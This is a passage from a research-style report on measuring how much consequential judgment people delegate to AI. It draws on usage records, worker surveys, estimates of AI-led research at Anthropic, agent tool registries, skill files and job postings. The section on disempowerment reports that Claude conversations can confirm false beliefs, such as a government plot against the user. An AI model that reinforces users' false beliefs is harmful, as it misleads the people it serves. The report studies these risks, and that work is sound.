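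Both models that rated tasks for the index come from Anthropic, as do the usage data that Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño compare with the index. Delegability correlates with recorded use of Claude at 0.69 across occupations and 0.86 across 101 countries. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño acknowledge that these correlations could partly reflect a tendency of one company's models to treat the same kinds of work as suitable for them. Richer countries also have more office work and more people who can afford AI, so the correlation across countries only weakly supports the ratings. Ratings from a third Anthropic model, which could search the web, closely matched the index, but that match could also partly reflect the models' shared tendency.

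Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga used models from three companies, which is a better design, although these models learn from much of the same text. It also exposes disagreements that might not appear among a single company's models. For the same 18 occupations, the share of tasks rated as having regulatory restrictions on AI use ranged from 11% to 44%, depending on the model.

More human ratings would help. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño planned to have three people each rate 1,500 tasks, but to save time and money they settled for the 300 that Jiménez Londoño's group rated with help from students. They didn't record who rated which task, so nobody can tell how much the raters disagreed, though Gan's audit suggests they could have disagreed a lot. People who do the jobs would be better raters. Someone who only reads that loan officers approve loans within specified limits can't know whether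 the officers at a particular bank weigh up each application or have been following a computer's score for years.

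## What do AI usage records and worker surveys show about actual delegation?

Scores for task descriptions show what people could hand over to AI. To find out what people actually hand over, researchers can study AI companies' records of how customers use their products, or they can survey workers. The most extensive published records are in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, the AI model behind Anthropic's chatbot and coding agent.

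### From a conversation to a statistic

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how researchers study conversations without reading them. Researchers write a fixed list of questions, and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. Software then counts the answers or groups similar ones, and discards any group small enough to threaten users' privacy. The researchers see only the totals and a short description of each group.

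For the Economic Index, Claude matches each conversation to the closest O*NET task and labels how the user and the AI divided the work. A conversation counts as automation if the user gives an instruction and takes the result, or only sends back corrections until the result is right. It counts as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check work they have done.

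In the January 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) classified just over half of conversations on Claude.ai as augmentation. Automation was more common among businesses that build Claude into their own software. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of these uses were automated.

Like the Human Agency Scale, these labels describe how much the user takes part, not who decides. If a loan officer decides to refuse an application and then tells Claude to write the letter, the exchange counts as automation, even though the officer made the decision. It counts as augmentation if the officer asks Claude whether to approve the application, asks several questions about its reasoning, and then follows its recommendation, although Claude has in effect made the decision.

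Matching conversations to tasks is also error-prone. An O*NET task combines an activity with its purpose in a particular job, but the AI model doing the matching usually doesn't know the user's job. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that the model therefore tends to choose tasks with generic names. For example, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations end up under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit at work do so as part of another task, such as drafting a legal document.

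Bick and colleagues compared task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot with their own survey of workers. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. The ten most common tasks made up between 46% and 61% of use in the companies' data but only 22% in the survey. Generic task labels such as "editing" leave out the purpose of the work, which is the most useful information for measuring judgment because only the purpose shows what is at stake. A judge polishing a ruling and a parent polishing a party invitation both count as editing.

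The Copilot data come from *Working with AI* (2025), a study by Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft. The researchers labelled about 200,000 conversations from 2024 twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI did. The Economic Index doesn't label the two separately. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's activity is operating office equipment, while the AI's is training someone to use it. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap. An index of judgment could use the same distinction to separate an AI that advises a loan officer from one that processes the loan, though it would still need data on whether the officer followed the advice.

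### How much does Claude decide by itself?

The January edition also introduced a rating of how much autonomy users give Claude, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), which is closer to a measure of discretion than the automation label is. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that users gave Claude the least autonomy for calculations, translations and short factual answers, where the request largely determines the result. They gave it the most for making apps, websites, games and presentations, which require it to choose among many possibilities.

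The June edition compared ordinary chats and sessions in Cowork, an agent for office work, with sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Autonomy was 0.37 points higher on average in Claude Code. About a third of the gap arose because people use the products to make different things, and the rest because people delegated more in Claude Code when making the same things. Blog posts, for instance, took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The gap narrowed to 0.26 points when both groups used Claude Sonnet, a mid-range model.

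People may therefore delegate more because a new product makes it easy, even if the AI is no more capable. This makes delegation harder to track over time. If users move from chats to agents, an index based only on chats could show no change while delegation was rising quickly. Anthropic has also changed its methods. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) covered one week in February, whereas the June edition used continuous sampling and a new system for classifying what Claude produced.

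Like Doshi and Moore's scale, the autonomy rating does not measure stakes. A user who asks whether a contract allows them to evict a tenant gives Claude almost no autonomy, but the tenant's home may depend on the answer.

### Who makes the decisions in a coding session?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions in Claude Code sessions. A model listed every meaningful decision in about 400,000 sessions by roughly 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. The model classified each decision as planning, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, or execution, such as which files to change, and attributed it to the user or to Claude.

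On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and in each turn Claude took around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users kept control of execution, and about 16 when it controlled the planning.

This is much closer to a record of delegated judgment than a label for automation is, and researchers could apply the same method to lending or benefit claims. However, the user's measured share of decisions depends on how finely the model divides up the work. If a session contains 5 planning decisions and 20 execution decisions, a user with the average shares makes 3.5 of the planning decisions and 4 of the execution decisions, or 30% of the total. If the model had listed only 5 execution decisions for the same session, the user's share would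 be 45%. The method also counts each decision equally, whatever its stakes.

The study also supports the argument that delegation can increase people's control. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for users who seemed to know their subject well, compared with 5 for novices. Sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices, and novices were far more likely to give up when something went wrong. But part of the link between expertise and success may come from the method. Claude judged people's expertise partly by what they asked it to verify, and passing tests were one of the signs of verified success. A user who asked Claude to run tests could therefore have scored higher on both expertise and success.

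Anthropic excluded sessions that ran without a person taking part, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. People would be least likely to make the decisions along the way in those sessions.

### How much is at stake?

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (November 2026) was the first independent study to rate the stakes of Claude conversations. Shao, Zhao and colleagues designed the questions at Stanford University, and Anthropic ran them on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Claude judged how hard each task's outcome would be to undo, how many people outside the user's team would see it, and how much harm a mistake could do, then put the task in one of four tiers.

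| Tier | Example | Share of conversations with a task | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | Draft of a team presentation | 24% | 16% |
| Consequential | Email to a client that needs careful wording | 44% | 29% |
| High stakes | Regulatory filing | 12% | 8% |
| No task to rate | Casual chat | – | 34% |

The study's headline result is the 56% in the top two tiers, which *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as "over half of Claude conversations". That figure excludes conversations with no task to rate. Among all conversations, the share is about 37%. The consequential tier is also broad. It includes carefully worded client emails and internal budget forecasts that affect how a company allocates money. The high-stakes tier is closer to consequential judgment as defined here. It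 was most common in legal and financial guidance, where it made up about 24% of conversations.

Even a high-stakes rating doesn't show what Claude contributed to the task. For example, correcting the spelling in a contract and choosing its liability clause both count as working on a contract. Shao and colleagues used the five-level Human Agency Scale to measure how users and Claude shared the work. They found that the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18%. The second pattern was most common in making presentations (59%) and rare in personal medical guidance (5%).

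These figures would look the same whether people handed over chores and kept important matters for themselves, or asked a lot of questions about their symptoms and then believed every answer. Medical conversations involve a lot of human input because the patient has to describe the problem.

Users took Claude's output without changing it in 21% of ephemeral tasks and 13% of high-stakes ones. Substantial reworking rose from 46% for ephemeral tasks to 60% for consequential ones, then fell to 52% for high-stakes tasks, where users more often asked Claude to explain what it had produced. In their results, Shao and colleagues describe these users as scrutinising the output closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they warn that human oversight may weaken "precisely where it matters most". Both interpretations are possible, because someone who asks for an explanation may be checking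 the answer or may be unable to check it.

The labels have had little testing. The researchers compared Claude's answers with their own on ten public conversations per question and found that 56% matched. They then reworded the questions until all the answers matched on those same conversations, so this perfect match doesn't show how accurate the labels would be on new ones.

### Conversations that could disempower the user

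*Who's in Charge?* looks for disempowerment itself in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12–19 December 2025. Two of its four authors also worked on the original gradual disempowerment paper. In this study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In one of its examples, someone who wants to protect a forest but has no time asks AI to write a comment on a development proposal. If the comment misstates their position, their action doesn't express their values.

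Transcripts rarely reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers rated each conversation's potential to disempower someone, from none to severe:

- Reality distortion potential: the AI could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user leaves moral judgments to the AI, such as whether they are a good person.
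- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to a partner.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three, occurring in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two each occurred at the severe level in more than 0.01% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software development.

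The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. An indicator based on user satisfaction could therefore improve as people gave up more judgment. The share of rated conversations with such potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why. The mix of people giving feedback may have changed, for instance.

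The study considers people disempowered when they end up with false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that don't fit their own values. Deference and lost skills don't count in themselves. Children reasonably defer to their parents, and a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS can still go where they want. By this standard, a loan officer who follows an AI system's recommendations isn't disempowered if the recommendations match what the officer would want.

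This is a sensible way to study individuals, and it avoids treating every convenience as a loss. But the argument about gradual disempowerment also depends on whether institutions still need people. If every officer at a bank follows a system whose recommendations match their values, none of them is situationally disempowered, yet the bank could do without them. If those recommendations later changed, the officers might be unable to resist. An index of delegated judgment should therefore include deference and lost skills, even though they may be harmless to the person.

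The low rates also aren't evidence that little judgment is passing to AI at work. The researchers first filtered out conversations with negligible relevance to disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and their categories mostly describe personal life. An official who lets Claude decide a routine benefit claim might hold no false beliefs and feel no conflict with their values, so the conversation could be rated harmless.

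### What workers report

Surveys can cover what happens after a conversation with AI ends, and they include people who don't use it. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, conducted by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos between 10 and 19 July 2026. Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling home addresses, so the results don't depend on who volunteers for online polls. Respondents answered questions about ten common O*NET tasks chosen to represent office work.

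Twenty per cent of respondents reported that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such tasks were analysing data (7.1%), reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%). The question covers the respondent's whole team, so several colleagues could report the same change, and the 20% figure doesn't mean that a fifth of workers have each replaced somebody with AI.

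The question is valuable because the answers show who did the work before. A manager who now asks AI which products are losing money, instead of asking an analyst, may have as much say as before. The analyst loses influence, as with the officials who drafted a minister's letters, and a survey of managers alone would miss that loss.

For most tasks, AI still does only part of the work. Among people who design computer systems or software, 57% use AI for that task, but only 10% hand over all or nearly all of it. For each of the other nine tasks, that share is below 7%.

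Respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and reworked or redid most of the output in 5% of cases. Although this seems to conflict with Shao and colleagues' finding that users most often rework what Claude produces, both could be true, since a person might spend an hour revising a report with Claude and then change two words before sending it. The edits also don't show how carefully anyone read the output. People make few corrections when the work is good, but also when they approve it without checking, which is the problem of nominal approval.

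### How well does exposure predict use?

Bick and colleagues used a larger survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, with about 5,000 respondents in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. A commercial company recruited the respondents online, and the researchers weighted the answers to match official labour statistics. They showed each worker the ten most important O*NET activities for that worker's occupation, then asked which ones the worker did and which of those the worker regularly used generative AI for.

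The researchers compared the answers with four sets of exposure scores, including those from Eloundou and colleagues and from Felten, Raj and Seamans. Depending on the set of scores used, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, and between 7% and 44% of the differences between tasks.

An index of judgment that relied on exposure to AI would tend to underestimate AI use among workers with the most discretion. Use was higher than exposure suggested in work with a lot of autonomy, where people face fewer barriers to trying new tools and have more to gain from working faster. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their exposure suggested, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules or limited technical skills.

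Adoption also varies a lot among people who do the same work. Four in five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six had rates above 70%, and no task had a rate above 70%. If 40% of loan officers use AI to assess applications, an average for the occupation describes neither the users nor the non-users. Bick and colleagues found that people who already use AI for some tasks are more likely to use it for others, so adoption within occupations may continue to deepen even if AI doesn't improve.

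Neither survey included a question about whether AI had made a decision. Bick and colleagues' question about regular use would also miss rare but important choices, such as a yearly revision of credit policy. At little extra cost, interviewers could ask workers to recall the last important decision they made with AI and say who chose the options and whether they would have noticed a bad recommendation.

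For the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic matched about 9,700 survey respondents with samples of their own Claude sessions, which could help test whether people's accounts match their behaviour. Those who used Claude in the most automated way were more optimistic than others about AI's effect on their pay, job security and autonomy at work over the next year. More experienced workers thought AI could do a smaller share of their tasks, and many respondents said it lacks judgment.

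This is weak evidence that heavy delegators gain autonomy, because enthusiasts may be both more willing to delegate and more hopeful. The respondents were also regular Claude users, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Still, the design shows that companies willing to survey their users could compare how much users think they decide with how much their sessions suggest they decide.

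### When AI leads the work

Most usage figures measure how often AI helps with work, but in September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how often it leads. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), an article on the news site Engadget, reported that Claude led an estimated 26% of that work in August 2026, under human supervision. The figure for February was below 1%.

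An indicator of delegated judgment needs this distinction between leading and helping, because a count of AI-assisted research projects would miss a change in who chooses which questions to pursue, which results to believe and when to stop. The reported division of work also changed greatly within six months, much faster than O*NET's updates could track.

The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models, so Claude helped judge how much of the work Claude led, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong. The share also depends on how the raters divide the research into pieces and how much weight they give each piece. Suppose a scientist chooses a research question and Claude designs and runs fifty experiments to answer it. Raters who counted experiments would call the project almost entirely AI-led, but raters who weighted choices by importance might credit most of it to the scientist.

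In an earlier survey, from August 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers reported using Claude in about 60% of their work but being able to "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it (Anthropic, 2025). These figures aren't comparable with the models' ratings of the company's work, because they come from people describing their own work. The gap between use and full delegation still shows that it would be misleading to treat the share of work that involves AI as the share that AI leads.

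Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate alongside measurements of how well people oversee AI agents' actions and how the company allocates computing power. Other employers would also do well to publish the share of AI-led work together with a measure of oversight. If AI leads a quarter of a bank's lending decisions, the bank's position depends greatly on whether staff can stop any given decision.

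### Who can check the records?

Outsiders have had only limited success in checking what happens inside Anthropic. In November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds in *When AI Builds AI* that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

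Access to ordinary usage records has improved slightly. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, including the Stanford team, write their own questions about Claude conversations. Anthropic kept the right to review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but it could not block unflattering findings. It has also published the aggregate data, so others can reanalyse the answers.

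But they can't reread the conversations, so mistakes are hard to find. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that some questions worked well on public chats but failed on Claude conversations. It once withheld all the answers to a question from researchers at Oxford because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model. Claude also tends to give an answer even when a conversation contains almost no evidence for one. If asked who made each decision, it will probably name someone, so an index based on such records would need "impossible to tell" as an option.

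These records also cover only one company's customers. People choose Claude for particular kinds of work, and its interface and behaviour affect how much they delegate. If a welfare agency switched from Claude to a competitor, the decisions it had delegated would disappear from Anthropic's data even though people had not resumed making them. A reliable national figure would require asking comparable questions across several companies, using the same definitions and treating chats and agents the same way.

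The most serious gap is the lack of data on institutions. The outside studies used only individual customers' accounts, and Anthropic excluded data from businesses' team and enterprise plans and from software that connects to Claude directly. The studies could therefore include a loan officer who asks the chatbot for advice, but not a bank that has replaced all its loan officers with software that sends every application to Claude and acts on the reply.

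## What do the tools built for AI agents show?

A language model by itself only produces text, so a bank that wants AI to approve or reject loan applications has to connect it to the lending system. It does this with a tool, a function that an agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model, such as the status of a loan. An agent with no tool for approving loans needs a person to act on its recommendation, even if that person never questions it. Tools therefore help show whether an agent has the authority to make a choice final, an element of consequential judgment that exposure scores, surveys and chat records mostly miss.

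Most public agent tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A developer writes a small program, called a server, that offers one or more tools to any compatible agent. A calendar server, for example, might have one tool for listing appointments and another for creating them. Developers publish many of these servers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, or in online directories. The entries have descriptions and dates, so researchers can see what agents were equipped to do in a given month without reading anyone's conversations.

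Public tools can also appear before equivalent mainstream products. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, points to an unofficial Google Calendar server that appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added calendar tools to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August.

But many published servers don't work. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly selected 400 servers from those in the official registry that run on the user's own computer, then tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Of these, 48.8% started and responded, 13.3% needed credentials, and 37.5% failed, though some of those might have worked on a second attempt. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) similarly found that 49.1% of 17,630 entries in several unofficial directories were valid.

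A new tool doesn't necessarily make a new kind of work automatable, either. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) cites an analysis of 116 official servers in which 92% of the tools were thin wrappers around functions that the companies' software already offered. For instance, ordinary software could already issue a refund, but a refund tool lets an agent choose when to issue one.

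### From reading to acting

Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into three types:

- Perception tools read or search for information, such as the contents of a database.
- Reasoning tools analyse information or make plans.
- Action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money.

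Human raters agreed with the model on 81% of the tools they checked. They also agreed fairly well with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

Stein estimated use from monthly downloads and found that action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months. Among servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. The share rose mainly because tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer became more popular. Action tools made up only 36% of published tools, so the increase depends heavily on which servers people downloaded.

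The study had download data for 3,854 of the servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool that reads files and three that change them, a hundred installations would add 100 perception uses and 300 action uses, even if nobody changed a file. Thirteen servers also account for 79% of the downloads from NPM, one of the two download sites in the study, so classifying a few popular servers differently could change the result.

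Download counts also leave out servers that users reach over the internet without installing anything. Afsar found that the share of servers in the official registry available only this way rose from 42.6% to 49.7% between mid-July and late August 2026. The shift towards action is believable, because tools for operating browsers and computers did become much more popular, but the 65% figure doesn't measure how much of agents' work consists of actions.

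An agent's tools also don't show who made a decision, only whether the agent could carry it out. Someone who tells an agent to pay a particular invoice has delegated only the execution, but the agent still needs an action tool. An agent that ranks job applicants may only need to read their files, even though its ranking could determine who gets an interview.

An agent with an action tool may still have to wait for a person's approval, depending on how its user has set it up. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened.

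Another problem is that the descriptions of tools for browsers and computers don't show what people use them for. An agent could use the same browser tool to order lunch or to reject an insurance claim. General-purpose tools like these grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the period. Stein acknowledges that if this continues, researchers will learn less about particular sectors by tracking tools.

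### How much is at stake?

To estimate the stakes of each tool, Stein had the model choose one of 12 broad domains of work, then one of roughly 400 groups of tasks, then a single O*NET task. Stein assigned the tool the rating that workers in the matching occupation gave to the impact of their decisions, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Stein calls a rating below 50 low stakes, 50 to 75 medium and above 75 high.

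By this measure, most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Software development and other IT work accounts for 67% of all tools, and servers for this work receive 90% of downloads. The concentration extends beyond public directories. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined 43 sets of tests for AI agents and found a similar focus on computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management work is 88% digital by their estimate but makes up only 1.4% of the test examples.

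The medium-stakes finding is less informative than it sounds because Stein's medium band runs from 3 to 4 on O*NET's original five-point scale, and few occupations score below 3. Tools matched to occupations at random would therefore rarely count as low stakes. Software developers are an exception, with a rating of about 39 on the converted 0–100 scale, where 3 becomes 50. So a tool for editing code would count as low stakes if the model matched it to a developer's task, but medium stakes if it matched the tool to a systems administrator's task.

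Stein also notes that tools for high-stakes occupations typically support lower-stakes subtasks, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions. An image tool matched to a doctor's task would still get the doctor's rating.

The matching is also uncertain. Human raters agreed only weakly when they assigned servers to the 12 broad domains (a kappa of 0.32), though they agreed more on individual tools (0.57). Stein considers the more detailed levels less reliable and mostly reports results for the broad domains. But a stakes rating depends on the exact occupation, which comes from the most detailed level.

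Finance is the main exception to the medium-stakes pattern. High-stakes financial occupations have more action tools than Stein's curve relating stakes to the number of tools predicts. But that curve explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so large deviations from it aren't remarkable.

A count of payment tools is better evidence, because it depends on what the tools do rather than on anyone's occupation. Servers that can make payments increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, notes a concentration in cryptocurrency, where payments may be irreversible. But the number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, close to the 36-fold growth in all public tools over roughly the same period, so payment tools may just have spread along with everything else. Some of the overall growth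 probably came from tools becoming easier to write, since the share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their code rose from 6% to 62%.

Stein also graded payment servers by how directly they could make a payment. Servers in the lowest grade only display information. Those in the next grade create a payment request, those in the third pay through another company's service, and those in the highest pay directly. Researchers could grade tools for other decisions in the same way. A tool for benefit claims might only display a claim, draft a decision for an official to confirm, or make the final decision.

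Developers could make this easier by using the protocol's optional labels, which indicate, for example, whether a tool only reads data or might destroy it. But Afsar found that 58.8% of the tools on working servers had no such labels.

### Can a tool do the whole task?

Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) uses a stricter test. Cohere, an AI company, collected 696,291 tools from seven public directories in May 2026 and released them as a dataset called the Agentic Task Ecosystem. For each tool, Cohere found the closest O*NET task and asked a language model whether the tool could carry out that task from start to finish. A tool fails if it only informs a person or handles only one step of a process that a person coordinates.

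Only 2.6% of the tools passed. They cover 1,380 tasks, about 15% of the tasks Cohere considers possible to do with software. Of 923 occupations, 419 had no tools.

This test can exclude the tools that matter most for judgment. For example, O*NET's loan approval task includes referring some applications to management, so a tool that only records approvals would probably fail, even though recording an approval makes the decision final. Cohere grouped the failed tools into 1,136 categories, and 693 of these categories are pieces of work smaller than an O*NET task. Agents can combine such tools, so the 2.6% doesn't show how much work agents can do. An agent with a browser might also do some of the work in the 419 occupations that have no tool made for their work.

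Cohere describes 2.6% as a minimum because its data leave out companies' private tools. This is reasonable for the number of tools that pass, but the percentage would fall if most private tools performed only small steps. The test also relies on tools' descriptions, so some tools that pass may not work.

Cohere then compared its results with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores in the 178 occupations with enough tools. Exposure and tool coverage correlated at 0.54, so developers tend to build more for occupations that researchers rated as exposed. But exposure didn't predict which part of a job the tools reached. Cohere ranked each occupation's tasks from routine to specialised and found that tools reached the specialised end in computing and healthcare but stayed near the routine end in legal, production and sales work. The healthcare result is based on only five occupations.

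Two occupations with the same coverage could therefore be losing very different kinds of work. A loan officer can spend more time on difficult applications if tools take over the arithmetic, but may be left collecting documents if they take over the approvals. Specialised work doesn't always involve consequential judgment, though. A statistical calculation can require years of training but leave no choice about the answer, while someone with much less training may decide whether a family receives benefits.

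Cohere also compared its tools with the survey in which Shao, Zope and colleagues asked workers what they wanted to automate. Across 65 occupations, the tools tracked experts' ratings of what AI could do but had no relationship to workers' wishes. Developers may therefore automate a decision even when workers want to keep making it themselves.

### Instructions that people write for agents

A tool gives an agent an ability, whereas a skill file contains instructions for a particular kind of work. The file has a short description, which the agent uses to decide whether the skill fits its current task, followed by the detailed instructions. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. By July 2026, *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) had found 3.8 million skill files in public GitHub repositories, about half of them exact copies of another file.

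Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, use this collection to calculate an Agentic Adoption Index. They argue that a skill file is better evidence of delegation than a chat, because someone has taken the trouble to specify how an agent should do the work. After removing duplicates and files unrelated to work, they had 887,568 skills. A language model turned each skill's description and each O*NET task into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured how similar these lists were. A task's score is its average similarity to all the skills:

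score of task t = [sim(t, s₁) + sim(t, s₂) + … + sim(t, sₙ)] / n

Here s₁ to sₙ are the skills and n is 887,568. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the tasks' importance. Computer programmers have the highest score, 0.191, and oral surgeons the lowest, 0.041.

Because the index averages over every skill, it measures how closely a task resembles the average skill and is insensitive to specialised work. Suppose developers published 1,000 new skills for approving loans, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the loan officer's approval task. If the task had scored 0.11 before, its score would rise by less than 0.001. Counting the skills that closely match each task would show this change much better.

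The index correlates at 0.56 with a measure of which tasks AI could learn, at 0.47 with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, and at only 0.26 with recorded use of Claude. Lee and colleagues suggest that people build skills only where AI can do the work reliably, while trying a chatbot takes almost no effort. Alternatively, the index may, like exposure scores, mostly separate office work from manual work.

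Lee and colleagues' most interesting result is that scores rise with pay in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fall with pay in those that require a master's degree or more. They propose that the work of these highly educated professionals may be hard to specify in advance, or that the professionals may be choosing not to hand it over. The second explanation would mean that some of the people with the most discretion are protecting it. However, physical work may also explain some of the low scores. The twenty lowest-scoring occupations include oral surgeons, podiatrists, dermatologists and dentists, who work with their hands, and adjusting for exposure to AI, as Lee and colleagues did, may not have removed this effect.

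Publishing a skill doesn't prove that anyone uses it, and many files may be templates or demonstrations. But the instructions could be very useful for measuring how much judgment people delegate. A skill for reviewing expense claims might list exact rules, require the agent to ask a manager about unusual cases, or leave the decision to the agent. Lee and colleagues analysed only the short descriptions. Destefanis and colleagues published the full text of each distinct skill, so other researchers could check how often people tell agents to decide for themselves and how often to ask someone.

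### Why the headline figures differ

The 65% is a share of downloads and the 2.6% is a share of published tools, and the two studies set very different standards, so the figures need not conflict. The table shows how each measure would classify a tool that only records a loan approval.

| Measure | What it is based on | Treatment of the loan approval tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of action tools | Downloads of servers | Counts as an action each time someone installs the server |
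| Tools that do a whole task | Published descriptions of tools | Probably excluded, because it does only one step |
| Agentic Adoption Index | Descriptions of skills | No effect unless someone publishes a skill for approving loans, and almost none even then |

None of these measures would show that the bank had stopped asking an officer to confirm each approval. Researchers could detect this only if they knew how the bank had set up its agent and what the agent did.

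### The tools that companies keep private

A bank is unlikely to publish its loan approval tool, since the tool would be useless to anyone without access to the bank's systems. Private tools may be the norm in business. An interviewee told The Pragmatic Engineer, a technology newsletter, that the typical MCP user connects an agent to their own company's data through an internal server. This is one person's impression, but it fits with how some large companies work.

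According to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, Uber has built a system that automatically turns its internal services into agent tools. One of the agents that relies on this system makes 1,800 code changes a week. Neither the tools nor their use would appear in a public directory.

The gap probably distorts the public figures as well as lowering them. Cryptocurrency may be prominent in the public data partly because anyone can write a tool for a cryptocurrency wallet. Decisions about loans, benefits, hiring and medical treatment mostly go through systems that are closed to outsiders. Only a bank, for example, can connect an agent to its own lending system.

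Uber's system includes a private registry of its tools, so at least some companies already have a list of what their agents can do. These companies could report how many of their tools can make a decision final, how often agents use those tools, and how often a person has to approve the result first.

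## What can job postings add?

A bank that keeps its agents' tools private still has to describe its jobs publicly to attract outside applicants. Most postings include a date and the employer's name, so researchers can compare what a bank wanted from a loan officer in 2022 with what it wants now.

### How an advertisement becomes data

Several companies collect job postings and sell the data. *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job* (Deming, 2021) describes one of them, Burning Glass Technologies, which gathers ads from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites. The company removes duplicates, assigns each job to a standard occupation, and records details such as the employer, location and required experience. It also matches phrases in the ads to a list of thousands of standard skills.

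The hardest part of using job postings is that employers describe the same duty in hundreds of ways. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 752.6 million Chinese ads posted on five recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. Removing exact copies left 116 million distinct descriptions. A language model split a sample of 2.31 million of these into short phrases, each covering one duty, skill or condition. Software grouped similar phrases, and a model judged about 520,000 borderline pairs. One resulting entry, "maintain client relationships", covers 797 wordings. The researchers then used search patterns to check every ad for every entry, and found about 16 entries per ad.

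Job titles can also mislead. When software compared titles by meaning, it put a "health-checkup client manager", who sells check-ups, next to laboratory doctors. Chen and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the job category each platform had recorded for the ad.

They also kept 20,721 requirements separate from 44,479 tasks, which commercial skill lists tend to mix together. This separation is useful for measuring judgment because almost any candidate can claim to meet a requirement like "sound judgment", while a task like "approve loans up to $50,000" gives the employee authority over a decision.

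### Dates, employers and differences within an occupation

Researchers can update figures from job postings every month. By contrast, Chen and colleagues point out that O*NET's task list for computer programmers changed little between the 2015 and 2026 releases, even though programmers' work changed a great deal.

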